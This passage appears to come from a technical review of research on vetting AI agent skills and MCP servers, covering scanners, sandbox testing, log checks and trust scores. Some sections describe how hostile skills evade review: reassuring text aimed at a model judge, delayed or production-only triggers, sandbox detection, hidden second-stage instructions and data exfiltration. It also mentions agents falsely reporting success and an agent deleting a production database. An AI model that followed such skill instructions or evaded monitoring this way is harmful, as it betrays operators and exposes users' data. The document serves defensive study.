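SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills in Bhardwaj's test and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. The test was easy because he generated all 540 skills, based many of the attack types on the same incidents as the tool's patterns, and put nothing suspicious in the harmless half. As he acknowledges, real harmless skills routinely use the network and run other programs. The tool missed all eight attacks that relied on confusing one package name with another, because detecting those requires a list of known packages, which the skill's folder does not include. Pattern matching alone found all 250, and tracing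 the flow of information found no others, so the test provides little evidence about whether formal methods catch more malicious skills than an ordinary scanner.

Wen and colleagues apply formal rules to the prose as well, in a system named Semia:

1. A language model translates the skill into simple facts, for example that an outside message can cause the wallet to sign a payment.
2. Software checks that the facts fit together, turns them back into English and measures how far the result has drifted from the original. If the drift is too large, the model tries again.
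3. Eleven fixed rules search the accepted facts for dangerous paths, such as one from an outside message to an irreversible action with no approval on the way.

For clawnads, Semia finds a path from an incoming message to a signed transaction and prints it, so the developer can check each step. The same facts always produce the same verdict. On 541 expert-labelled skills, Semia had 97.7 percent recall and 84.5 percent precision. It also found 17 previously unknown critical flaws, all of which the maintainers of OpenClaw's registry confirmed.

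Semia's weak point is the translation. If the model leaves out a fact, the rules cannot find a path that depends on it, and translating again may produce different facts. The corrections in step 2 raise F1 from 86.6 to 90.6 percent, but they do not make the translation as reliable as a proof. Even a correct finding shows only that a skill allows a dangerous sequence, which an agent might still refuse to carry out.

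### When the skill's text addresses the reviewer

A model that reviews a skill has to read text written by the publisher, who can use that text to influence the review. The publisher might add a comment claiming that the security team has already approved the skill, or asking for a favourable verdict. Bhardwaj raises this objection against tools that use a model as judge. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, a summary of the Palo Alto Networks study, concedes that the company's own method is not robust against someone who has read the paper and writes descriptions to confuse the model. The objection is serious because the publishers most likely to try this are the ones the review is supposed to catch. Human reviewers can be fooled too, but an attacker can test attempts on a model as often as they like before publishing.

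One response is to make it harder for the model to clear a skill. Liu, Wang and colleagues accept a vulnerability when the model confirms it with a confidence of at least 0.6, but require at least 0.8 before the model can overturn a finding from the fixed rules. On their labelled set, this led the model to wrongly clear 23 percent fewer vulnerable skills. The higher threshold helps with mistakes the model makes at low confidence, but a well-written deception may make it confident in a wrong answer.

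Wu and colleagues go further and do not let the model clear a skill at all when other evidence is strong enough. They flag a skill if

*V* ∨ *M*

is true, where *M* means that the model judges the skill malicious and *V* means that the structural evidence reaches a high level of risk. In one real case, a skill contained disguised code that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The model labelled it safe, and the structural evidence flagged it anyway. The protection is weaker for attacks made entirely of prose. When only the instructions support a suspicion, and they contain fewer than two warning signs, Wu and colleagues cap the risk below the level that triggers *V*. The verdict then rests on the model, which has just read the attacker's text.

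Semia reduces the problem in another way, by using its model to translate the skill rather than give the verdict. A misleading passage could still corrupt the translation. Comparing the translation with the original should expose some omissions, unless the passage also distorts the comparison.

Text in a component that is meant to influence its reviewer can be evidence of hostile intent. A PDF skill, for example, has no obvious reason to mention its own security review. When components used undeclared instructions to try to control an agent, Wu and colleagues' classifier attributed 96 percent of the attempts to hostile intent, although nobody checked those labels by hand. Looking for such text works against crude attempts to influence the reviewer, but not against a description that is merely reassuring.

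The objection is a good reason not to use a model as the only check, but a much weaker reason to avoid using one at all. If the model can only add warnings, the operator is no less protected than with the fixed rules alone. The model can't remove the rules' false alarms, however, so a person still has to clear them.

### Why the registry scans disagree

Several teams have run these methods across whole registries, with results that appear to conflict.

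| Study | Skills analysed | What it counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one of 14 vulnerability patterns | 26.1% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 36.8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Malicious payload that a person confirmed | 1.9% |
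| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 | At least one mismatch with the declaration | 80.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 | Malicious according to the classifier | 8.8% |
| Wen and colleagues | 13,728 | At least one critical risk | More than half |

Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, skills in languages other than English, and 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed. Malicious skills may have been especially common among those 7,353, so the study may understate the problem. The researchers found that 40.6 percent of skills with scripts had a vulnerability, compared with 24.2 percent of those without. Recently updated skills were no safer than neglected ones.

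ToxicSkills, a study by Snyk, scanned the marketplaces ClawHub and skills.sh in early February 2026. The scanner combined fixed rules with several models, and people then reviewed hundreds of the skills. The study confirmed 76 malicious payloads. It found security flaws of any kind in 1,467 skills, and prompt injection (text that hijacks the agent's instructions) in 2.6 percent of ClawHub skills. These results don't support the report's headline, which gives "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36 percent of skills. Snyk also tells readers that a skill they installed in the past month has a 13 percent chance of containing a critical flaw. That would be true only if people chose skills at random, and Snyk's critical-level checks flagged none of the top 100 skills on skills.sh.

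Wu and colleagues collected OpenClaw's registry in early 2026 and found 250,706 mismatches. Their figure of 80 percent excludes mismatches that fit none of their categories, and including those raises it to 91 percent. A classifier labelled about two-thirds of the mismatches by cause and attributed 81.1 percent of those to developer oversight and 18.9 percent to hostile intent. The 8.8 percent of skills in the table is also a prediction, not a count of proven attacks.

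Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A flaw is a weakness that someone could exploit, whatever the author intended. For example, a developer might forget to remove a working password from SKILL.md before publishing.

A suspicious pattern is one that often appears in attacks but may also appear in legitimate skills. For example, a skill for penetration testing may read stored passwords because it is designed to. Liu, Wang and colleagues built a scanner that flagged 67.4 percent of the security skills in one sample. They reviewed 60 of the flagged skills by hand and judged 68.3 percent of them to be legitimate tools.

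A mismatch is a difference between what a skill declares and what it contains. For example, a skill that reads a spreadsheet and saves a cleaned copy has a mismatch if its metadata mentions neither action. Wu and colleagues' classifier detected hostile intent in only 8 percent of cases where a skill reads one file and writes another without declaring it.

Calling a component malicious requires evidence that its author meant to do harm. Snyk describes skills with a disguised setup command that sends the user's cloud credentials to an attacker, which is hard to explain innocently. Evidence this clear is much rarer than suspicion. Liu, Wang and colleagues found high-severity patterns, which they describe as likely malicious, in 1,619 skills. But when they examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, only 23 showed clear signs of malicious intent. They advise readers to treat their 26.1 percent figure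 as "patterns warranting review".

The other findings matter even though the rate of proven malice is low. The clawnads skill does not appear malicious, but it has a flaw that could empty a wallet. Snyk's count of 76 is also a minimum, because people reviewed only some of the skills. Koi's count for ClawHub at around the same time was more than four times as high.

### Commands that are not in the files

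All of these methods rely on being able to predict much of what the agent will do from the files. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) tested this on a deliberately narrow sample of 40 skills from different publishers. The researchers sorted the code in each skill's document by type, had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 follow the document inside an isolated container, and compared the agent's commands with the code in the document.

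Of the 93 commands in one set of results, only 3.2 percent appeared word for word in the documents, 60.2 percent were reworked versions of what the documents contained, and 36.6 percent were of a type that did not appear there. In another set, covering 144 commands and 39 skills, the 50 commands of absent types came from only 14 skills. For most skills, then, the document was a fair guide to the kinds of commands the agent would use, even though it rarely gave the exact wording. The paper explicitly rejects the conclusion that static analysis is blind.

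This problem affects bundled scripts less, because the agent usually runs them as the publisher wrote them. But 88.5 percent of the skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues analysed had no scripts, so the agent must compose any commands itself. The agent's changes are not always for the worse. When one command from the document failed, the agent downloaded the file and displayed its contents instead.

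## Running a component under observation

Instead of predicting a component's behaviour from its files, an operator can run it and record what happens. In behavioural verification, the operator runs the component in a sandbox, an isolated environment with monitoring, and compares what it does with what it declares. The PDF skill that uploads forms has to send them over the network, where a monitor can record the transfer however the publisher worded or disguised the script. But the monitor records only what happens during the test, and a publisher who expects a test can write a skill that behaves well until the test ends.

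### How 98,380 skills became 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a revised version of *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, narrowed 98,380 skills down in three steps:

1. Static checks for 14 suspicious patterns flagged 4,287 skills.
2. Running those 4,287 skills produced at least one warning sign in 762.
3. Two reviewers confirmed 157 of the 762 as malicious.

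The researchers ran the 4,287 skills in isolated containers. Monitors recorded network traffic, file changes and system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or sends data. The containers also held decoy credentials (fake API and SSH keys). A skill that sent one of these to an outside address was almost certainly stealing credentials.

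The researchers also had to imitate users. They started each skill in the ways its documentation described, and had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write a typical, an unusual and a hostile request based on the skill's description. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs and a 60-second time limit.

A skill went to the two reviewers if it transmitted the decoy credentials, contacted an address its documentation did not mention, decoded and ran disguised code, or unexpectedly sought administrator rights. The reviewers separately read the logs, inspected the code, compared the documentation with the observed behaviour and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers said so with a confidence of at least 2. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89.

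They did not confirm the other 605 skills as malicious, about four in five of those with a warning sign. Most were harmless tools for security work, such as password managers and penetration-testing utilities. The log of a legitimate password manager can resemble the log of a program that steals passwords, so a person still has to review it.

The confirmed cases show why a log still helps. A skill named `math-calculator` gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Another was a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three lines added to a file of almost 500. The added lines instructed the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A tired reader could easily miss them, but the upload would still appear in a network log. In 115 of the 157 skills, the researchers found at least one capability that a user could not have inferred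 from the documentation, most often a network address.

One publisher used a template to produce 54.1 percent of the 157 skills, imitating well-known brands, so the attacks are not all independent. A method that recognised only that template would catch more than half of the set.

### What the researchers could not trigger

Liu and colleagues report that their method has 99.6 percent precision, measured on 300 skills, half of them malicious. But they drew the malicious half from the 157 skills the method had already confirmed, and the harmless half from skills that had matched no suspicious pattern. The test therefore left out the hardest cases, such as the password managers. The figure also doesn't match their count of false alarms, which averaged 0.6 per round over five rounds. That makes three false alarms against at most 150 correct detections, or a precision of about 98 percent.

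Precision is probably still high, because two people had to agree on every case. The registries also reviewed the reports and removed all 157 skills, although a registry has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have reported.

Precision does not measure how many malicious skills the method missed. To estimate that, two researchers read 413 of the 4,130 candidates that the method had not confirmed. They found that:

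- 93.2 percent contained triggers that never fired during the test.
- 4.9 percent were legitimate security tools.
- 1.9 percent were attacks that needed more than one session, for example because the skill stored its harmful part in one session and ran it in a later one.

The triggers included 24-hour delays, a requirement for administrator rights, and checks for the name of a production server (one that does a company's real work). One confirmed skill, Stealth Ops, downloads its second stage only if it has administrator rights on a production server outside office hours. A container that runs for a minute in a laboratory meets none of these conditions unless the researchers simulate them.

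If the sample is representative, the 4,130 candidates include about 78 attacks that the method missed and 3,850 skills with triggers that never fired. Liu and colleagues call the second group "dormant malware" in an appendix, which is too strong, and they concede there that they cannot confirm it. A deployment script may have a good reason to run only on a production server. Counting only the 78, the method caught

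157 / (157 + 78) ≈ 67 percent

of the malicious candidates. If every unfired trigger belonged to an attack, it caught less than 4 percent. The true figure could be anywhere between the two. Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that the static checks had passed, so any attacks among those are missing as well. The 157 are therefore a lower bound, and so is the share of 0.16 percent that they make up.

Longer runs would catch some of the delayed attacks, but they take a lot of server time. The researchers used a server with 256 GB of memory and gave each container 2 GB, so it could hold at most 128 containers at once. Running all 4,287 candidates for a full day each would take more than a month, and a publisher could still evade the test by setting the delay to two days.

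### How SkillDetonate follows stolen data

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness: a monitor may record an action without recognising it as theft. Its system, SkillDetonate, has an agent use a skill in a sandbox and bases its verdict on system calls and file access. It ignores the agent's opinion of the skill, so a skill cannot pass on the strength of a reassuring description.

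Some skills write their real instructions only after they start. The SKILL.md file may be harmless and tell the agent to run a small script, which unpacks a second file of instructions. SkillDetonate therefore watches the skill's folder for new instruction files and gives them to the agent in the same session, as if the publisher had shipped them openly.

Stolen data is also hard to follow through an agent. Suppose a skill tells the agent to read a password, encode it and include it in a web request. An ordinary monitor records a file being opened and, later, different-looking text leaving the machine. Nothing in the log connects the two events, because the data passed between them through the model's context.

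SkillDetonate solves this by never supplying the password. When the agent or a script opens a file that the operator has listed as sensitive, the sandbox returns a marker such as `#data1` instead of the contents. If the agent later writes `#data1` in a request, the data must have come from that file. For scripts, the system tracks programs and files rather than the text. Once a program has read marked data, every file it writes counts as marked, and so does every file written by a program that reads one of those, even if the data has been compressed or encrypted.

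Two rules turn this record into a verdict:

- **Confidentiality:** marked data must not reach a network address outside the operator's approved list.
- **Integrity:** once the agent has read the skill, it may write only to approved folders, and it must not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

Whether the sandbox described by Ji and colleagues would catch the uploading PDF skill depends on which files the operator has listed as sensitive. If the list includes the forms folder, the script reads a marker, sends it to the outside server and breaks the confidentiality rule. If not, the sandbox reports that the form does not exist, because it hides every outside file that is not on the list. The script then has nothing to upload, so the skill may pass. Listing only passwords and keys is therefore a poor way to test a skill that handles customers' documents.

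#### Results

The researchers tested each skill in its original form and in two disguised versions, one with the suspicious parts rewritten and one with the real skill packed into a file that a script unpacks.

| Skills tested | Number | Original | Rewritten | Packed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic malicious skills flagged | 150 | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Real malicious skills flagged | 622 | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 87.3% |
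| Harmless skills flagged | 50 | 2% | 4% | 0% | 2% |

SkillDetonate's detection held up well when skills were disguised, whereas Cisco's static scanner went from catching 98.6 percent of the real skills to about 10 percent. SkillDetonate also caught 89.3 percent of synthetic skills with a third disguise, designed by other researchers. Including those lowers its average on synthetic skills to 94.8 percent.

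Tracking where data goes mainly prevents false alarms. When the researchers switched tracking off, SkillDetonate caught almost as many attacks but flagged 16 percent of the harmless samples, because it could no longer distinguish a skill that only reads a sensitive file from one that sends the contents away. When they stopped giving the agent newly unpacked instructions, detection of packed skills fell from 95.3 to 30 percent.

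The 2 percent false-positive rate is the least certain of these results. It is based on three false alarms in 150 samples, which came from only 50 skills. Even if the samples were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7 and 5.7 percent. The harmless skills also came from the synthetic benchmark, so they may be simpler than the skills people publish. Ji and colleagues did not measure false alarms on real harmless skills, among which Liu and colleagues' reviewers found many password managers and security tools.

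The 87 percent may be too high as well. The researchers started with 703 real malicious skills and left out 81 whose harmful effect they could not reproduce on a single Linux machine. They argue that these exclusions make 87 percent a lower bound on recall. That seems backwards, because an operator with the same sandbox would presumably miss most of the 81, and missing all of them would lower recall to about 77 percent. The synthetic benchmark also leaves out attacks that work by deceiving a person, which is how ClawHavoc got users to paste a command into their own terminals.

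#### Why it missed real attacks

Most of the misses happened because the agent read the harmful instruction and did not follow it. It may have refused, or decided that a condition did not apply. The result therefore depends on the agent used in the test. A cautious model can make a malicious skill look clean, and an operator who then gives the skill to a more obedient model may discover the attack only after it has happened.

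Other attacks failed because the sandbox lacked something they needed, such as an account, an API key or a working server at the attacker's end. A few skills ran past the 900-second limit.

A hostile publisher can also try to evade detection. Ji and colleagues point out that a skill can instruct the agent to check whether it is in a sandbox and to behave well if so. SkillDetonate's markers may make this easier, because a script could open an SSH key and find `#data1`, which is good evidence of a test. The researchers suggest more realistic sandboxes, simulated external services, repeated runs with different wording, and an agent trained to follow every instruction it reads. They acknowledge that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal every hidden behaviour.

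The test takes about two and a half minutes and 14,100 tokens per skill, so it is practical to run once before installation. An operator can use the same method on an MCP server that runs locally, but not on a remote one, though neither research team tested any servers.

### Metere's test of the runtime's log

SkillDetonate looks for particular kinds of harm. Metere proposes a narrower test that checks whether the runtime's log fully accounts for what changed. In his scheme, a skill must pass it on every test run before an operator may label the skill TESTED.

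The test needs a corpus, meaning a fixed set of objects that the agent can change, such as the files in one folder. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the state of the corpus before the run, *s*<sub>1</sub> its state afterwards, and *L* the runtime's log. Then

*D* = delta(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>)

is the collection of changes that an observer finds, and

*S* = {*r* ∈ *L* : *r*.type = irreversible.executed and *r*.ok = true}

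is the collection of irreversible actions that the runtime approved and recorded as successful. The run passes if and only if

*π*(*D*) = *π*(*S*)

where *π* keeps only the operation and the target of each entry. Repeated entries count separately.

Suppose a user asks the agent to fill in `tax.pdf` and delete `draft.pdf`. The gate approves both actions, both succeed, and the runtime logs them. Afterwards, an observer finds exactly those two changes:

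*π*(*D*) = *π*(*S*) = {(overwrite, `tax.pdf`), (delete, `draft.pdf`)}

The run passes. Now suppose that a bundled script also blanks `payroll.pdf` without going through the gate. The log is the same as before, but

*π*(*D*) = {(overwrite, `tax.pdf`), (delete, `draft.pdf`), (overwrite, `payroll.pdf`)}

*D* has an entry that *S* lacks, so the run fails.

Metere shows that a passing run is free of four faults:

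- **F1, gate bypass:** something changed without an approved request, as with `payroll.pdf`.
- **F2, forged record:** the log lists an action that never happened.
- **F3, silent failure:** an approved action failed, but the log records a success.
- **F4, wrong target:** the gate approved an action on one file, and the change affected another.

*D* is hard to observe correctly in practice. If the agent overwrites `tax.pdf` twice with approval, the log has two entries, but comparing the folder before and after shows only one changed file. The run would fail although nothing went wrong. Sending an email changes no file, so the corpus has to include the outbox. An operator would need to record changes as they happen, in every system the agent can affect.

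#### The 27,000 runs

To test the criterion, Metere had groups of agents work destructively on folders of imitation company documents. One agent acted as a "cleaner" that proposed deleting old files, and another as a "consolidator" that proposed merging them. He varied the number of files (10, 50 or 200), agents (2, 4 or 8) and rounds (5, 10 or 25), which gives 27 settings. For each setting, he ran five scenarios 200 times:

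27 × 5 × 200 = 27,000 runs

One scenario had no fault. In each of the other four, his program inserted one of the faults F1 to F4 halfway through. All 5,400 runs without a fault passed, and all 21,600 runs with a fault failed.

This perfect score is weak evidence of how well the criterion would detect a malicious skill. The inserted faults were exactly the four that the criterion defines as failures. Each one makes *D* differ from *S*, so a correct program that compares the two will find it, and Metere himself calls the criterion "mechanical within its detection envelope". The runs confirm that the program works across different numbers of files, agents and rounds, but they do not measure how often real attacks produce one of these faults.

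In Metere's other, less artificial experiment, models from ten families generated 9,724 harmful and legitimate requests, and his runtime had to block the harmful ones. It blocked 76.3 percent of them with no false alarms. A fuller version that also monitored behaviour blocked 80.2 percent and wrongly blocked 0.6 percent of the legitimate requests. Metere attributes the misses to models that refused to attack or produced malformed requests, and reports 100 percent recall on the requests that had the form of a fault. That figure has the same problem as the first experiment, because it excludes attacks that the criterion was not built to recognise. The runtime also included a scanner for sensitive data, so the result does not isolate the criterion's effect.

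#### Theft that changes nothing

The criterion cannot detect data theft that leaves the corpus unchanged, as Metere acknowledges. For example, the PDF skill could fill in `tax.pdf` with approval and also upload a copy. The upload doesn't change any file in the folder, so *D* still equals *S* and the run passes. Unless some other control blocks or reports the upload, the skill could get the TESTED label while stealing every form.

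This gap is serious because data theft is common. Liu and colleagues found techniques for sending data out in 90 of the 157 malicious skills they studied (57.3 percent). Metere recommends a separate control on outgoing data, and SkillDetonate's markers could serve as part of that control.

The criterion also doesn't cover content. If the agent fills in `tax.pdf` with an attacker's bank account number, the operation and the target still match the approval. The criterion can also miss an attacker who changes a file while the agent is making an approved change to it. It is still a good check on whether the gate and the log are working, and an operator will need a checked log to reconstruct an incident.

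### What a flag or a pass is worth

Suppose an operator has a test with SkillDetonate's reported recall of 87 percent and false-positive rate of 2 percent. How much to believe its verdict depends on how common malicious components are where the operator gets them. If a share *p* of components is malicious, the test has recall *r* and its false-positive rate is *f*, then the share of flagged components that are malicious is

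*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

and the share of cleared components that are malicious is

(1 − *r*)*p* / ((1 − *r*)*p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*))

The table applies these formulas to 100,000 components at two rates. The lower rate is the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed on their two registries. The higher one is roughly what Koi found on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign.

| | 0.16% malicious | 12% malicious |
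|---|---|---|
| Malicious components | 160 | 12,000 |
| Malicious and flagged | 139 | 10,440 |
| Harmless but flagged | 1,997 | 1,760 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6.5% | 86% |
| Malicious but cleared | 21 | 1,560 |
| Share of cleared components that are malicious | 0.02% | 1.8% |

At the lower rate, more than nine in ten flags are false alarms, because harmless components are so numerous that the 2 percent that the test wrongly flags far outnumber the malicious ones. A flag still raises the chance that a component is malicious from 0.16 to 6.5 percent, which is enough to justify having a person look at the component but not enough to accuse the publisher. At the higher rate, an operator could reasonably refuse nearly everything the test flags.

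A pass is weaker evidence than a flag. With these error rates, a flag multiplies the odds that a component is malicious by 43.5, while a pass divides them by about 7.5. Even after passing the test, a component from the dangerous registry is about 11 times as likely to be malicious as an untested one from the safer registries.

These figures are illustrative. The 0.16 percent is a lower bound, the 87 and 2 percent come from different sets of skills, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which is uncertain. At the 0.16 percent rate, about 17 percent of flags are correct if the true false-positive rate is 0.7 percent, but only 2.4 percent are correct if it is 5.7 percent. An operator can get a better estimate by running the test on harmless components that the organisation already uses and counting the false alarms.

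Running the same test twice is of limited help, because an agent that ignored a harmful instruction the first time may well ignore it again. A person who investigates each flag adds more, since they can ask why a skill needs the data it reads.

### What clean runs prove

Operators also want to know what they can conclude about one particular component that has run many times without doing harm. Suppose that each run has the same probability *p* of a harmful action, that one run does not affect another, and that the monitor recognises every harmful action. The probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a streak that long would happen only 5 percent of the time:

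(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 300 clean runs, this gives 0.00994, or just under 1 percent. When there are many runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

A harm rate of 1 percent may be too high for a component in constant use. An agent that uses it 50 times a day would cause harm every other day on average. Lowering the upper bound on the harm rate to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs. That is more than five days of continuous testing on one machine, at the two and a half minutes that Ji and colleagues needed for each skill. Five clean runs, the most that Liu and colleagues gave each skill, only lower the bound to 45 percent.

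The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. A skill that waits 24 hours before it steals anything will pass 300 one-minute runs. Its chance of doing harm is zero on the first day and close to certain afterwards, but the bound assumes a fixed probability. That assumption is also wrong for a skill that acts only on a production server. If all 300 runs use the same sample form, they reveal little about how the skill handles forms with attachments or in other languages.

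This reasoning suits honest mistakes better than deliberate attacks. If a colleague's skill deletes the wrong file whenever two names are similar, varied testing will reveal this sooner or later, because nobody designed it to hide the fault. A hostile publisher can make a skill misbehave only under conditions that a tester is unlikely to create.

### A trust value based on task success

A similar statistic can measure usefulness instead of harm. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe a service from their company, Zep AI, that writes skills from records of tasks that agents have already completed. It gives each skill a trust value, which is the lower end of the 95 percent Wilson score interval for the skill's success rate. For an observed success rate *p̂* in *n* trials, with *z* = 1.96, that is

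(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

When every trial succeeds, *p̂* = 1 and the formula reduces to

*n* / (*n* + *z*²)

Twenty successes in 20 trials therefore give 20/23.84, or 0.84. One success in one trial is also an observed rate of 100 percent, but it gives only 0.21 because the record is so short. One failure in 20 trials lowers the value from 0.84 to 0.76.

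The service also counts a trial as a success only if a tool, an authorised person or an outside system has checked the result, because an agent may report that it finished a task when it did not. Chalef and colleagues note that the service can establish who submitted a check but not whether the check was right.

The trust value does not decide whether agents may use a skill. It determines when the service labels a skill "established". By default, the service admits new skills automatically once they pass its scans and other checks, so agents can find a skill before it has any trials. A separate search weight sets its position in the results:

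*w* = (*k* · *n*/(*n* + 1) + *s*) / (*k* + *t*)

Here *n* is the number of independent successful attempts the service used to write the skill, *s* is the number of successes in *t* later trials, and *k* sets how much the original attempts count. With *k* = 5, for example, a skill based on one attempt starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 after 20 successes in 20 trials.

The service never runs a new skill to test it. Chalef and colleagues consider this impractical because it would require a sandbox and the credentials of every customer's application. Customers can require a test before admission, but they have to run it themselves.

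A high trust value does not show that a skill is safe. Suppose the PDF skill fills in 20 forms correctly, a separate program checks every field, and the script also uploads every form. The skill still earns a trust value of 0.84, because the program checks only the forms, not network traffic. Attackers have a reason to publish skills that work well, since people uninstall the ones that don't. The malicious prediction-market skills on ClawHub, for example, contained a working search tool.

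Success rates are an imperfect measure even of usefulness, because a capable agent might have succeeded without the skill. In one test by Chalef and colleagues, a strong model passed 97.3 percent of the tasks without any skills, so a skill that contributed nothing would have earned a high trust value. The researchers recognise this and measured usefulness properly by giving weaker models the same tasks with and without skills. The skills raised pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

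An operator could apply the Wilson formula to safety by treating each monitored run as a trial and each run with no forbidden action as a success. If all 20 runs were clean, the formula would again give 0.84, so the component could still do harm in 16 percent of runs. The PDF skill would have no clean runs if the monitor recorded its uploads.

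## When a verification stops applying

A clean test describes only the conditions under which the operator ran it. A verification is therefore a finding about one combination:

(*h*, *m*, *P*, *D*, *K*)

Here *h* is the hash of the component's files, *m* the model that uses it, *P* its permissions, *D* its dependencies (the outside code and content it relies on) and *K* the other components installed with it. When one of these changes, some of the evidence is usually still valid, and the operator has to collect the rest again.

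Take an honest version of the PDF skill, without the upload script, that an operator has read and tested.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases an update | The publisher's record, if the new signature is valid | File review, static analysis and test runs |
| A dependency changes | Hash, signature and review of the skill's own files | Test runs, and any analysis that assumed the old dependency |
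| Content at a web address changes | Hash, signature and review of the skill's own files | Review of the fetched content, and test runs |
| The operator switches models | Hash, signature, file review, and script tests that involved no model | Test runs with an agent |
| The operator widens permissions | Hash, signature and file review | Test runs with the new permissions |
| The operator adds another component | Findings about each component alone | Checks of the combination |

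### Updates and dependencies

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers on the MCP Registry with more than one version. Of these, 51.1 percent had changed their description, packages or web addresses. Many of those changes were probably harmless, since even rewording a description counts as a change. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2 percent) moved their remote service to a different host under the same name, and the protocol does not notify installed clients of such a move. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations. The registry does not store tool definitions, so its history cannot show changes to the tools.

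An update can also widen an agent's powers without breaking anything. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands. Version 0.1.35 added an input that selects the shell. Every old request still worked, but an operator's rule written for one shell no longer determined what the agent could run. Across 39 server packages, 412 of 580 backward-compatible schema changes widened some input. At least 76 of those 412 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. The paper also surveyed eight clients and related products, and none of the six whose behaviour could be determined asked for approval again when a tool's inputs widened.

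Skills seem to change less often. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that 969 software-engineering skills on ClawHub, a majority, had only one version.

According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, the security vendor Noma Security found a similar contrast between skills, which are usually static files that people update by hand, and MCP servers set to `@latest`, which download the newest version each time the agent loads. A malicious release could then reach the operator the next time the agent starts, without a new decision to install it. The contrast depends more on the setup than on the format, because an operator can pin a local server to one version and some tools update skills in bulk.

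Orca Security, another vendor, found a bulk update of this kind on one prominent skill marketplace. The command updated every installed skill at once, without letting users review the changes or pin a version. The marketplace scanned each skill when it was new and again only once it became popular, so a skill could change and still display a clean result from an earlier scan. Orca examined only this marketplace, and other tools, such as GitHub's `gh skill` command, do support pinning.

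Even a pinned version can behave differently over time. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although their versions stayed fixed, three of them after a reinstall. A reinstall can bring in newer dependencies, and a server may rely on an outside service that changes. When a tool's responses change, the earlier tests no longer fully describe it, even if the change is harmless.

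### Content fetched while the skill runs

Some skills download their own replacements. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) describes one for Moltbook, a site that agents use. The skill has the agent check for a new version every few hours and save the new instructions over the old ones. A hash check would detect the overwritten file, but not instructions that an agent reads from a web page without saving them.

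A skill's address can also come under someone else's control. Some marketplaces link to a skill on GitHub instead of keeping a copy. *Context Matters* (2026) warns that if the publisher abandons the account name, somebody else may be able to register it and supply a different skill. The paper recommends immutable snapshots, which would keep the reviewed files available.

### A new model or wider permissions

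Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, gave several models the same pairs of skills, which together could download and run a program, and directly asked the models to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the attack in all 39 trials and issued both the download and run commands in 36. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. An operator who tested only with Sonnet would have seen no attacks and learned little about how Haiku would behave. In a separate control, the models complied most often with no skills installed, so they differed mainly in their willingness to follow the request.

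Wider permissions also weaken a test record. If the operator tested the PDF skill in a container with no network, the tests cannot show what it sends once it has a connection. Tests run with narrower permissions also understate the damage an honest mistake can do. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) recounts how Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025 with no attacker involved. The deletion would have failed if the agent had lacked permission to delete the database.

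### Combinations of components

Suppose one skill can read files but not use the network, and another can use the network but not read files. Neither can send a file to a stranger alone, but an agent that has both can. In symbols, if Cap(*A*) is the set of capabilities of skill *A*, the agent has

Cap(*A*) ∪ Cap(*B*)

and the operator has to check this union against the list of forbidden combinations.

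Wang and colleagues did this for 651 ClawHub skills that each passed alone, which form 211,575 pairs. Their scanner flagged 22 percent of the pairs under at least one of ten forbidden patterns. Two language models and then a person reviewed 200 of the matches, and the team estimates that 18.2 percent of all matches were real risks. With a further assumption about how matches overlap, about 4 percent of pairs were risky. At that rate, 20 of these skills picked at random would form 190 pairs, about eight of them risky.

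This probably overstates the risk a second skill adds for many operators. An agent that can already read files and use the network has the dangerous combination before anyone installs a skill. The check matters most when each component brings its own access, such as when one MCP server reads the company's files and another sends messages.

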